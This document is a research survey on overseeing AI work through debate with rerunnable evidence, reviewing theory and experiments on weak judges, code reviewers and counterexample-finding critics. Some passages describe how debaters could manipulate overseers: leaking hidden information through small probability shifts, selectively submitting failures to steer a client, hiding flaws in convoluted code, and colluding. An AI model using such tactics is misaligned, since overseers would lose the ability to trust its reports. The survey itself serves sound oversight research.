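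Even one training step is too much for the referee to run, so a second phase finds the first operation, such as one matrix multiplication, where the two records differ. If the companies set up the operation differently, the referee checks the client's description of the network. If they fed in different numbers, the referee checks those numbers against their source, which the companies have already agreed on. The referee runs the operation only if the same inputs gave different outputs, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the network.

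A debate with runnable evidence fails if two honest parties can get different results from the same program. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics chips add in different orders, so their results can differ, and the referee would then find an honest company guilty. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order. It made training a 1-billion-parameter model 67% slower on one powerful chip and 374% slower on a weaker one, and it works only on a single chip at a time. That is still far less overhead than a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, which takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

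Ordinary software has its own sources of variation, such as the clock, random numbers and the order in which parallel tasks finish. The proposer should hold these constant as part of the environment in step 1, or record them so the machine can replay them.

The guarantee also requires at least one honest party. If all of them are dishonest, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that one's wrong answer. Arun and colleagues want parties that are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, for instance because they rent from the same data centre. Two debaters that are copies of one model and run on the same provider's machines may fail this condition. Competition between the parties helps, and according to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one protocol from this family is already used commercially to give competing parties a reason to tell the truth.

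### When some of the steps need a person

Some work includes steps that no machine can run. A review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, must decide whether each study has a clear methodological flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extended halving to such cases. The proposer states what the work looks like at its midpoint, the critic picks the half that it thinks contains a mistake, and they repeat this until one step remains. The judge checks that step, which may mean asking a person one question.

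For a computation of T steps that needs S units of memory, each debater does work proportional to about T log T, the judge does work proportional to about S log T, and the number of questions to people stays fixed however large T is. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge have a feasible amount of work. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In a second version, the proposer writes out the whole computation, the critic points to one mistake, and the judge looks only there, which is similar to a critic presenting a failing run. This version relies on cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing one another's answers, so a debater who lies must keep the lie consistent across copies.

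People also disagree with each other, so the protocol treats a judgement as a probability. In the caffeine example, the proposer might say that three quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. If the critic objects, the judge asks raters and rules for the proposer if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. Small errors at many steps can add up to a wrong conclusion, so the theorem assumes that shifting every judgement by a small amount changes the final answer by at most K times that amount.

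The number of questions can be large even when it is fixed. The published protocol requires 192 · d² · log 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1 and the natural logarithm, that is about 20 million samples for a single dispute. The constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version would need far smaller ones.

Two other assumptions are also demanding. A person must in principle be able to check the whole record of the work, step by step, even though no one does, and the debaters must predict people's judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both among their open problems.

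### Theory from September and October 2026

The theorems on doubly-efficient debate require an honest debater that can work through the whole computation. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that this becomes infeasible when a claim splits repeatedly into sub-claims. In their protocol, the proposer splits the claim and says which sub-claims are true. The critic either shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on single sub-claims, in which case the proposer loses, or picks a sub-claim at random to dispute. The critic does not need to know which sub-claim is false.

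Suppose a conclusion holds if most published papers support it, and the proposer says two thirds do. If the conclusion is false, the proposer miscounted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it listed as supporting. Checking one listed paper at random therefore catches the lie with probability at least 1/4. If the proposer says that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, one miscounted paper is enough to overturn it, and a random check may catch it only one time in 50. Li and colleagues define a number ρ for this, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Over d levels of splitting, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. They prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if the debaters and the judge can learn about the parts only by asking for human judgements.

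This limit makes sampling a poor way to check a codebase. "The codebase works" usually requires every part to work, and for a claim of that form ρ equals the number of parts. If one part in 10,000 is faulty, a random pick finds it in an average of one debate in 10,000, and a global flaw may not be in any single part. But a critic who can run the whole artifact has a source of information that the theorem leaves out, so the limit does not apply to that critic in the same way.

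*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for a judge who makes mistakes. Suppose each check catches a false claim one time in 20, and the judge carries out each check correctly 98% of the time. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, the claim has to pass 60 checks, with a single failure rejecting it. A true claim is then guaranteed only about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of passing them all. Each question gives a fallible judge another chance to make a mistake, which is a good reason to put only one contested point to the judge in step 5. The paper's simulations used language models in place of people, so they don't show how often human judges make such mistakes.

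A debate can also reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a biased view. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater in the cross-examination protocol can shift each reported probability by too little to lose the debate, and so pass the judge information about an unrelated matter. The total information passed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers propose looking for small deviations that persist over a window of rounds, which limits this particular tactic but gives the judge more work.

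A critic with runnable evidence can choose which failure to submit. Suppose that in each debate it finds ten failing tests, and it is trying to get the client to replace the payment module. It could submit the test that involves payments every time. Each counterexample would be valid and each ruling correct, so someone would notice the pattern only by comparing the submitted tests with all the failures the critic found.

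## Do weak judges decide better when the evidence has been run?

A clean rerun takes machine time and complicates the debate, so it is only worth doing if it improves the verdicts. Researchers have tested debate and executed evidence separately. In some experiments, a judge followed a debate about code conducted entirely in words. In others, a single reviewer read the results of executed tests without a debate.

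### Debates about code in words

Elasky and Nakasako had small models judge stronger ones. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. The stronger models wrote Python functions or solved ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. Debaters chose their own positions, and the judge could rule both right or both wrong.

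Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of the 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one, by 5.1 percentage points. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well when it saw the answers without any speeches.

The worst results came from Python tasks where two GPT-5-mini debaters each defended their own solution. When the judge saw only the solutions, it accepted 30% of the wrong ones. It accepted 39% after consultancy, where each debater argued for its solution without responding to the other. After debate, it accepted 90%. In rounds where both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge saw two confident opponents answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

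Each debater in this setting defended its own solution rather than acting as a critic, and finding a fault in the other's solution did not make its own any better. Elasky and colleagues later blamed the high acceptance rate on faulty tests and ambiguous specifications in the benchmark, so some of the solutions the judge accepted may have been mislabeled as wrong.

For their follow-up, Elasky and colleagues switched to 976 programming-contest problems with better tests and 120 puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2 set. One model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree with it. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that accepts every solution when 70% are correct has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it finds none of the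 wrong ones.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Contest code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
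| Contest code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, so the three successful pairings gained 7 to 16 points. The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. Debate helped only one of the three pairings that worked on code.

Even that benefit depended on the judge being weak. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with a 122B model, debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score under debate barely moved, but the score under consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 because the larger judge could find more mistakes without help. With the simpler prompt, the larger judge's gain was 1.9 points, which could have been due to chance.

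### Checking and summarising

The last two columns of the table show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done some checking of its own, such as tracing the code or making up an input, rather than mostly restating what a debater had said. Claude Opus produced these figures by reading samples of the transcripts and filling in a questionnaire on each. Nobody compared its answers with a human reader's, so the large differences between rows are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

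In the three successful pairings, the judges checked about as often in a debate as in a consultancy. In the other two, the judges checked less after a critic had spoken. The drop was largest when the judge saw the critic's opening statement but no rebuttals. In that format, gpt-oss-20B checked in 16% of cases, compared with 67% when it saw the solution alone.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and both failed in the other two. Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more, or whether both simply come with more capable models.

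In one of their examples, the judge summarised when it should have checked. gpt-oss-120B wrote a program that prints 4 when the input is 0, where the right answer is 1. The critic pointed to the input 0 but misstated the program's output as 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then drew up a table of test cases that gave the program a nonexistent special rule that prints 1 for input 0. It accepted the solution with a stated confidence of 0.99.

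Running the program on 0 would have taken a fraction of a second. The critic had already supplied that input, and its mistake about the exact output would not have mattered, because both 0 and 4 are wrong outputs.

### Nobody ran the program

The experimenters ran hidden tests to decide which solutions were correct, but the debaters and judges reasoned about the code without running it. Elasky and colleagues published two of the code debates in full, the one about the input 0 and one from the Qwen pairing that benefited from debate. The 16 records of the Qwen debate contain prompts, speeches and verdicts, but no run of the program. Elasky and colleagues also write elsewhere that the judge "is not actually running the program".

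In the Qwen debate, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number s, or print "No" if no such tree exists. A subtree's size is the number of nodes in it, including the one at its top. The total is smallest when all the nodes except the root hang directly from the root, which gives n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1. For n = 2 the only possible tree has a total of 3, so the input "2 2" (n = 2, s = 2) should produce "No". But the proposer's program printed "No" for small totals only when s was below n, so it printed "Yes" for this input.

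The critic traced five inputs by hand, including "2 2". For that input it wrote down the wrong expected answer, "Yes". The program would also print "Yes", so the critic recorded a counterexample as a pass.

While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out that the minimum was 2n − 1 and that "2 2" should be refused. But it had instructions to defend the position it had taken, so it kept arguing that the program was correct. The judge then chose its own input, n = 3 and s = 3, and correctly traced that the program would print "Yes" and a tree whose total is 5. The judge rejected both the solution and the critic's approval of it.

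Elasky and colleagues present this as a case where the critic gave the judge something to check. But the critic officially argued that the program was correct, so the judge reached the right verdict even though both debaters took the other side. The judge may have had a hint, since the critic's private reasoning appears in the same record as its speech, and the proposer's reply mentions concerns about boundary cases such as "2 2". Either way, the case is better evidence that the judge checked carefully than that the debate helped.

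A clean rerun of the critic's test would not have helped here. The program would have printed "Yes", as the critic expected, so the test would have passed. To catch the fault, the machine would have had to add up the subtree sizes in the printed tree and compare the total with s. For "2 2", the total is 3 and s is 2, and the check doesn't require knowing the right answer.

In other transcripts, running the program would have been enough to settle the question, because the problem statement gives the expected output for the examples being traced. One critic traced a correct program on the first example, forgot a line that lowers a counter, and reported that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same trace. In another debate, both debaters rightly said that a solution was correct, but the judge overruled them, citing a bug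 that the preceding line of the program prevents. The judge also traced one of the published examples twice and got two different wrong outputs.

Critics objected to correct solutions in 3.0% to 10.7% of debates about contest code, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% of debates about puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think this is because a wrong trace through code can easily seem plausible to a reader who does not run it, while a made-up puzzle rule has to fit several worked examples.

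In the second of the New York University pilots with judges who could not program, the experimenters ran each function and put a step-by-step record of its variables into the models' instructions. For a model that had to defend the wrong output, a separate copy of Claude 3 Opus first altered the record to fit that output. The experimenters saw at most a small improvement in the arguments, and the models still made obvious mistakes. The judges could not tell whether an argument relied on the real record or an altered one, because no neutral machine reran the function for them.

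### A single reviewer with official test results

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave weak models the results of executed tests, but their study has no debate. A coding agent tries to fix a reported issue in a real software project, and an older or smaller model reviews the agent's changes to the code (the patch). The reviewer reads the issue, the patch and some evidence about the agent's work, then answers "accept", "reject" or "uncertain".

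They collected 411 records of agents at work and labelled each by running the project's official tests on the result:

- GPT-5.4 produced 154 records on Python projects, and 101 of those patches were defective.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro produced another 59, of which 44 were defective.
- The remaining 198 came from Claude Sonnet 5 and from GPT-5.4 on other programming languages. In 61 of these the patch was correct, and in 137 the agent had changed nothing.

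Only the first two groups can show whether a reviewer catches real defects. In 76 of the 101 defective GPT-5.4 cases, the patch left out something it should have contained. For example, Django has a search option that should accept only true or false, and the agent added a check that the value was in `(True, False)`. Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the check let 1 through. The patch changes the right place, looks sensible and comes with its own test, so to catch the defect a reviewer has to notice a case that nobody wrote down.

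Reviewers who saw only the patch rarely noticed problems. Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine patches with omissions in the set the researchers used to design the study, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of defects. Giving reviewers the agent's complete record didn't solve this either, as Qwen-2.5-32B caught 17% of omissions with it.

Guo and colleagues then organised the evidence with a program that listed the changed code next to the issue's requirements and noted possible gaps, but nothing checked whether the notes were true. In a separate set of 15 artificial cases, each made by deleting one branch from a correct patch, naming the missing piece raised the share of defects Llama caught from 7% to 100%. So even a very weak reviewer can use a correct hint. On real patches nobody knows in advance which hints are correct, and reviewers given unchecked notes rejected more patches, both defective and acceptable.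 On the design set, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches.

For the main comparison, the researchers replaced or supplemented the notes with the result of the official tests. They used the 32 design cases to choose a format for each reviewer, then kept it fixed for the other 122 cases, of which 90 were defective and 32 acceptable.

| Reviewer | Catch, unchecked notes | Over-rejection, unchecked notes | Catch, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
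|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With unchecked notes, none of the six reviewers gave verdicts that depended much on whether the patch worked. Catch and over-rejection are within about ten points of each other in every row, and Llama rejected acceptable patches slightly more often than defective ones. Larger models did no better, and reviewers differed mainly in how readily they rejected any patch. Having each reviewer vote eleven times instead of five changed the share of correct decisions by one to three points on average.

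With official results, five of the six improved on both measures, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B got every case right. But the official tests also determined the labels, so a reviewer that saw "the official tests failed" had been shown the answer, and it was instructed to treat this as the decisive signal. Rejecting every patch that fails the official tests, without using a model, would also score 1.00 and 0.00. Guo and colleagues therefore call the result an upper bound. A real reviewer has no official tests, because anyone who had them would run them instead of relying on a reviewer.

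The comparison still shows that a judge unable to evaluate code can follow a decisive result when a trustworthy party supplies it, but does little better than guessing when given plausible notes. Most of the work in an oversight debate is producing the decisive result.

### Misreading a clear result

Some reviewers made mistakes even when they had the test results. Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the acceptable patches. The unchecked warnings included alongside the test results may have distracted it, although Qwen-2.5-32B received the same warnings and rejected only 9%.

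Llama-3.1-8B misread some test results. It rejected ten of the 61 correct patches from the groups without defects, even though those patches passed the official tests. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 accepted all 61. In one case, Llama wrote that the official tests had failed and cited the line showing that they had passed. All five of its votes were to reject that patch. The issue described how the software used to fail, and the model apparently mistook this description for the test result.

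The opposite mistake, wrongly accepting a submission, was rarer. In one case, an agent had changed nothing, and the tests for the new behaviour failed while those for existing behaviour passed. Llama cited only the passing tests and accepted the submission by three votes to two. Across 137 such submissions, Llama and GPT-OSS-120B each made this mistake once.

Guo and colleagues recommend that when a check gives a clear answer, a program should act on it without a small model rereading it. In an oversight debate, this supports having the machine record whether the test failed and asking the judge only about the contested point. Where possible, the judge should be able to answer without reading the raw output. During development, an execution error unrelated to the patch led the reviewer to reject four of five correct patches.

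### Without the official tests

To find out how much of the upper bound survives in realistic conditions, Guo and colleagues built a review system that never sees the official tests:

1. If the patch changes nothing, reject it.
2. If a static check, which analyses code without running it, finds an error that the patch introduced, reject it.
3. Have a model write a test from the issue and the patch. Discard the test unless it fails on the old code because the requested behaviour is missing. If it also fails on the patched code, reject the patch. If it passes there, accept the patch.
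4. If none of these gives an answer, Llama-3.1-8B reads the evidence and votes five times. A tie counts as "uncertain".

The researchers ran it once on 121 of the held-out GPT-5.4 cases and once on the Gemini cases:

| | Share of cases decided | Wrong among those decided | Catch | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 patches (121) | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Gemini patches (59) | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

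These results are poor. A reviewer that rejected all 121 GPT-5.4 patches would have been wrong only on the 32 acceptable ones, an error rate of 26%, compared with the system's 33%. Such a reviewer would be useless, so error rate is a weak measure of a reviewer when most of the patches are bad.

Over-rejection does more damage in ordinary use, where most work is probably acceptable. If 10 patches in 100 were defective and the system kept the same rates, it would reject about 8 defective patches and 59 acceptable ones. Using its verdicts as a training reward would work almost as badly. Acceptable patches would escape rejection 34% of the time and defective ones 24%, so the model would learn little about the difference between them.

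The first three steps decided only 36 of the 121 cases. The other 85 went to the last step, where Llama decided them and made 19 of the 21 wrong rejections. The system was meant to replace opinion with evidence, but most cases still depended on Llama's opinion.

The generated tests gave better grounds for rejecting a patch than for accepting one. When a test failed on both the old and the patched code, the patch was defective 82% of the time, compared with about 70% for all patches that changed anything. When a test failed on the old code but passed on the patched code, the patch was acceptable 30% of the time, about the same as for all patches that changed anything.

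Both percentages seem to be based on about 20 patches, because 14 or 15 of the 36 early decisions involved submissions that changed nothing. A larger sample could change the percentages considerably.

Among the design cases, the researchers took 18 generated tests that had produced no usable result and reran them in faithful copies of the projects' environments. This settled no additional case, because the tests themselves were faulty. No step of this system points out such faults, but in a debate the proposer would have a reason to do so.

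### A reviewer that can run code itself

A reviewer can also have tools to investigate for itself. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI built the reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Earlier reviewers typically saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. When the team gave a GPT-5 model access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

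In Guo and colleagues' experiment, unchecked notes raised both the catch rate and the over-rejection rate, so an improvement in both is what one would hope to see from real evidence. But the OpenAI team added repository access and execution together, so reading the files that call a changed function might explain the whole improvement. The reviewer was also a strong model, closer to a critic than to a weak judge, and nobody argued against it.

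Trębacz and colleagues decided to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They put the value of reporting a finding as

P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a true finding saves an hour, that checking any finding takes 10 minutes, and that a false one wastes another 30. A finding with an 82% chance of being right then saves an average of 0.82 × 60 − 10 − 0.18 × 30 ≈ 34 minutes. If a tenth of patches were defective, the weak system's rejections would have an 11% chance of being right, and each would lose about 30 minutes on average.

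In training, a false alarm doesn't take up a developer's time, so Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch as many errors as possible. An oversight debate may produce verdicts for training or for developers, so the acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the verdict will be used.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments had debaters submit runs for a neutral machine to repeat. The debates had no runs for the judge to rely on, and the reviewers who read test results had no opponent. An experiment on the full procedure would need at least the following conditions, with the same artifacts in each:

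| Condition | Can the critic run code? | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | No | Arguments and quotations |
| Private runs | Yes | Arguments and quotations, with no run results |
| Reported runs | Yes | The same, plus the critic's own report of its run |
| Clean reruns | Yes | The same, plus the neutral machine's result |
| Clean reruns, no reply | Yes | The critic's test and the machine's result, but no objection from the proposer |
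| Fixed rule | Yes | There is no judge, and the work fails if the rerun fails |

Comparing private runs with words only would show how much execution helps the critic find flaws. Comparing clean reruns with reported runs would show whether the judge needs the neutral machine or would do as well trusting the critic. In this second comparison, the debaters should sometimes have a reason to lie, and the altered records from the New York University pilots suggest how to arrange that. If judges do no better with the proposer's reply than without it, debate adds little once a test has failed. If the fixed rule does as well as the judge, the judge adds nothing to the machine's result. Consultancy and a judge working alone would serve as baselines.

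The artifacts should be too large for the judge to read, and some should have global flaws. The contest programs in Elasky and colleagues' debates were short enough to trace by hand, which is one reason the better judges could decide without seeing them run. The labels must come from tests or expert checks that no participant has seen, or the experiment will repeat the upper bound.

At least half of the artifacts should be acceptable, because critics who can run code may produce more bad tests as well as more good ones. Guo and colleagues had only 32 acceptable patches in their held-out set, so each wrong rejection raised the over-rejection rate by about three percentage points. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, an experiment needs about 290 flawed artifacts per condition if each condition uses different ones, and fewer if all conditions share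 them. Detecting a similar change in over-rejection takes about as many acceptable artifacts.

The experiment should include judges that check claims and judges that only summarise them. A clean rerun ought to help the summarising judges most, since the machine does the checking that they skip. The ten correct patches that Llama rejected give reason to doubt this, because the weakest judges may also misread the machine's output. The experiment should include human judges too. Among the studies described here, only the New York University pilots used them, and those judges never saw a run.

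## How often can a debater produce a counterexample when a flaw exists?

A clean rerun can confirm a failure only after a critic has found one. If the judge rejects work only because of a failing run, the catch rate on flawed work is the product of two rates:

catch = P(the critic finds a valid run) × P(the judge accepts it)

Suppose the critic finds valid counterexamples for 60 of 100 flawed artifacts, and the judge accepts 95% of them. Together they catch 57% of the flawed artifacts. A perfect judge would raise this to 60%, whereas a critic that found counterexamples for 80 would raise it to 76%. The judge's acceptance rate can already be high, as it was when Guo and colleagues gave weak reviewers the official test results. The critic's success rate also matters for training, because the proposer gets the same reward for flawed work that no critic can break as for sound work.

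Researchers have measured the first rate mostly on models working alone, writing tests or reviewing code, with no opponent and no judge.

### Breaking contest programs

In February 2025, Sinha and colleagues published REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. A model being tested had to supply a valid input on which the wrong program's output differed from the official solution's, but it did not have to give the correct output.

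The benchmark was designed to be hard. It favoured programs that another competitor broke after they had passed all the organisers' tests. It also left out 58 programs that failed within a minute on random inputs that a model had generated without seeing the code. Half of the remaining programs had passed at least 17 tests before failing one.

OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model, produced counterexamples for 8.9% of the programs. It could solve an estimated 48.7% of the same problems from scratch, based on a formula that compares its contest rating with each problem's rating, not on a count of actual solutions. Giving o3-mini the correct solution raised its counterexample rate only to 9.3%.

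Letting models run code up to ten times before answering helped only a little in one setup. DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%, and o3-mini did not improve. Running code reduced R1's invalid inputs from 45 to none, but most of its inputs still did not make the program fail.

Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That premise looks weak here, since o3-mini was apparently much better at writing correct programs than at breaking wrong ones. But REFUTE left out the easy refutations, so the 8.9% success rate is not an estimate of how often a critic would succeed against ordinary faulty code.

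A trusted reference program made a large difference for one of the weaker models. DeepSeek-V3 broke 2.4% of the programs when asked directly. When it searched random inputs, it broke 4.0% using its own reference program and 15.1% using the official solution. Random search without the official solution let o3-mini break 8.3%, about as many as its other methods did, but they were largely different programs. The search broke 6% of the set that o3-mini's earlier attempts had all missed, so a critic should probably try more than one method.

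### Training models to write tests

Later work reports much higher rates on similar tasks. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to break programs using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The trained model broke 37.0% of 911 wrong programs written by GPT-4o-mini, compared with 14.4% before training and 23.4% for GPT-4-turbo. It broke 51% of the easiest third of the programs and 21% of the hardest third.

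An ATGEN test counts only if the model also states the correct output. This is closer to a debate, where the critic must say what should have happened. It is also harder, because the inputs that expose bugs tend to be unusual cases whose correct output is difficult to work out. When training rewarded breaking inputs and correct outputs separately, the model's inputs broke 62.6% of the programs, its stated output was right 44.7% of the time, and both were true in 30.1% of cases.

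ATGEN also trained its test writer against an opponent. A second model wrote programs until one was wrong but passed the test writer's latest test. The test writer then had to break that program. This raised success from 34.0% to 37.0%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. A proposer trained against a fixed critic would also learn which flaws that critic misses, which is a reason to keep training the critic too.

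*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate. Its agent attacks submissions that passed the tests in a public dataset but failed the official ones. The agent can run the suspect program on small inputs and use Python to check its reasoning, for instance whether a number will overflow, before writing a program that generates the attack. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the submissions, or 23.8% with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and GPT-5-mini broke 51.4%.

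These results do not form a trend line, because the studies used different programs and counted different things as success:

| Work | Wrong programs | Model must supply | What counts as failure | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues (REFUTE) | Contest submissions that survive random inputs | Input | Wrong output | 8.9% |
| Li and colleagues (ATGEN) | Solutions by GPT-4o-mini | Input and correct output | Wrong output or crash | 37.0% |
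| Shi and colleagues (CodeHacker) | Submissions that passed weak tests | Input | Wrong output, crash, or too much time or memory | 64.8% |

REFUTE excluded programs whose only fault was running too slowly or using too much memory, while CodeHacker counts those failures. It is often easy to make a program exceed its time limit with a very large input, and the judge needs no oracle beyond the limit to confirm the failure.

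Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, explain why it is hard to train a model to produce counterexamples. A test earns a reward only if its expected output is right and the wrong program fails on it. A small model almost never manages both at first, so it gets nearly no reward. The researchers therefore reward correct outputs alone until about 75% of the model's tests are correct, and only then reward counterexamples. A developer who rewards a critic only for winning debates with valid runs could face the same problem.

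One 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of problems in a benchmark at the first attempt. When it wrote 16 solutions and kept the one that passed the most of its own tests, it solved 35.4%. This result measures how well the tests pick out a correct program from several candidates, but it doesn't give the share of wrong programs that the tests broke.

They also prove a bound on this kind of selection. Let α be the share of tests whose expected output is wrong, and δ the rate at which correct tests break even the hardest wrong candidate. With N candidates and K independent tests, the chance of selecting a wrong program is at most

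(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

provided that at least one candidate is correct and δ is larger than α. With 16 candidates and δ − α = 0.5, 46 tests bring the bound below 5%. With δ − α = 0.1, it takes 1,141. Bad tests cancel good ones here because nobody contests them. In a debate the proposer can object to a wrong expected output, so a bad test should waste the judge's time more often than it changes the verdict.

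### Bugs planted in real projects

Contest programs are short and take a single input. In *WITNESSGYM*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted 1,300 bugs in larger code, drawn from six real Java projects. They started from a passing test and used a coding agent to insert a bug somewhere in the code that the test runs. They kept the bug only if the test then exposed it, so every bug had at least one known way to trigger it. They removed the test before the evaluation.

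The agents received the project, the type of bug and its location, and had to write a test that exposed it. In half of the runs, they also received a list of the functions that the hidden test had passed through. On a sample of 900 cases, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 67.1% of the time without the list and 70.7% with it, an average of 68.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 59.4%, and the weakest of the six agents averaged 18.2%. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 are well behind the models that Kusama and colleagues tested, so current agents would probably do better.

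The results by type of bug come from a separate set with 50 cases of each type. Each case ran with and without the list, so GPT-5.4 had 100 tries per type:

| Bug | Successes in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| A value may be missing (null) when the same function uses it | 81 |
| A condition compares a value with itself | 78 |
| A counter skips some of the items that the code processes | 77 |
| A mistyped method name, so Java compares objects by identity rather than content | 75 |
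| The methods for comparing objects and for looking them up use different data | 70 |
| One part of the code leaves a null in a collection, and another part uses it later | 69 |
| A mistyped method name, so lookups of equal objects fail | 64 |
| The method for looking objects up is missing altogether | 64 |
| A condition is reversed or weakened | 64 |
| The code stores an item in a legal but wrong place | 62 |

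With 50 cases per row, a ten-point gap could be chance. Still, GPT-5.4 triggered the second null bug 12 fewer times than the first. Both cause the same kind of failure, but the second involves two parts of the program. For the other five agents, the gap was between zero and nine. The last bug in the table is hard for a different reason. It leaves the collection complete but in the wrong order, so a test that only checks that every item is present will pass.

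Success also fell as the hidden test passed through more functions. In Qi and colleagues' 400 cases with a reversed or weakened condition, GPT-5.4 with the list of functions exposed 80% of the bugs when the test reached at most 40 functions, and 52% when it reached 121 to 150. Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 76% to 40%. In the set with all ten bug types, GPT-5.4's drop was smaller, from 78% to 63%. The function counts describe the hidden test's path, and a shorter way to trigger the bug may exist, so they only roughly measure how long a chain the agent had to rebuild.

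The list of functions raised success by only 2 to 5 points for any agent. It shows where execution goes, but the agent still has to choose input values that reach those functions, prepare the stored data and write a check that detects the fault.

Rewriting the code around the bug also made the bug harder to expose. The rewrites made changes such as sending a call through an extra function or splitting a calculation into stages, and the hidden test still failed after each one. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 80% after one rewrite to 59% after ten. A proposer who wants to hide a flaw could write similarly convoluted code without making any false statements.

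Even the long cases leave out most of a critic's work, because the agent already knows the location and type of the bug. It doesn't have to search thousands of files, consider every kind of fault, or determine whether a bug exists. The benchmark also excludes tests that depend on outside services, the network or unpredictable timing. The online shop's double charge, caused by a slow bank, and its kettle miscount, caused by a lost reply, are therefore not typical of the faults Qi and colleagues measured.

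### Finding the bug without a location

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how often single review agents found known bugs. They collected 1,000 sets of changes from 98 open-source projects. Each set had introduced a bug that people later confirmed, but the agents were not told this. A review succeeded if a majority of three model judges decided that it described the known bug. The agents could run the code but did not have to submit a failing run.

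The agents spent 75% of their turns reading and searching and 8% running code. Among the six strongest models, 95.6% of runs opened the file that contained the bug, 80.2% made some finding about that file, and 56.2% found the bug. In about two out of five of these runs, the agent opened the right file but missed the bug.

Some of those misses came from believing the code's author. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Running the condition would have checked that claim. In another task, a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Claude Opus 5 caught a bug that other models missed. It found the bug by fetching about 25 archived web pages and running the new code, which worked on only two of nine livestream pages.

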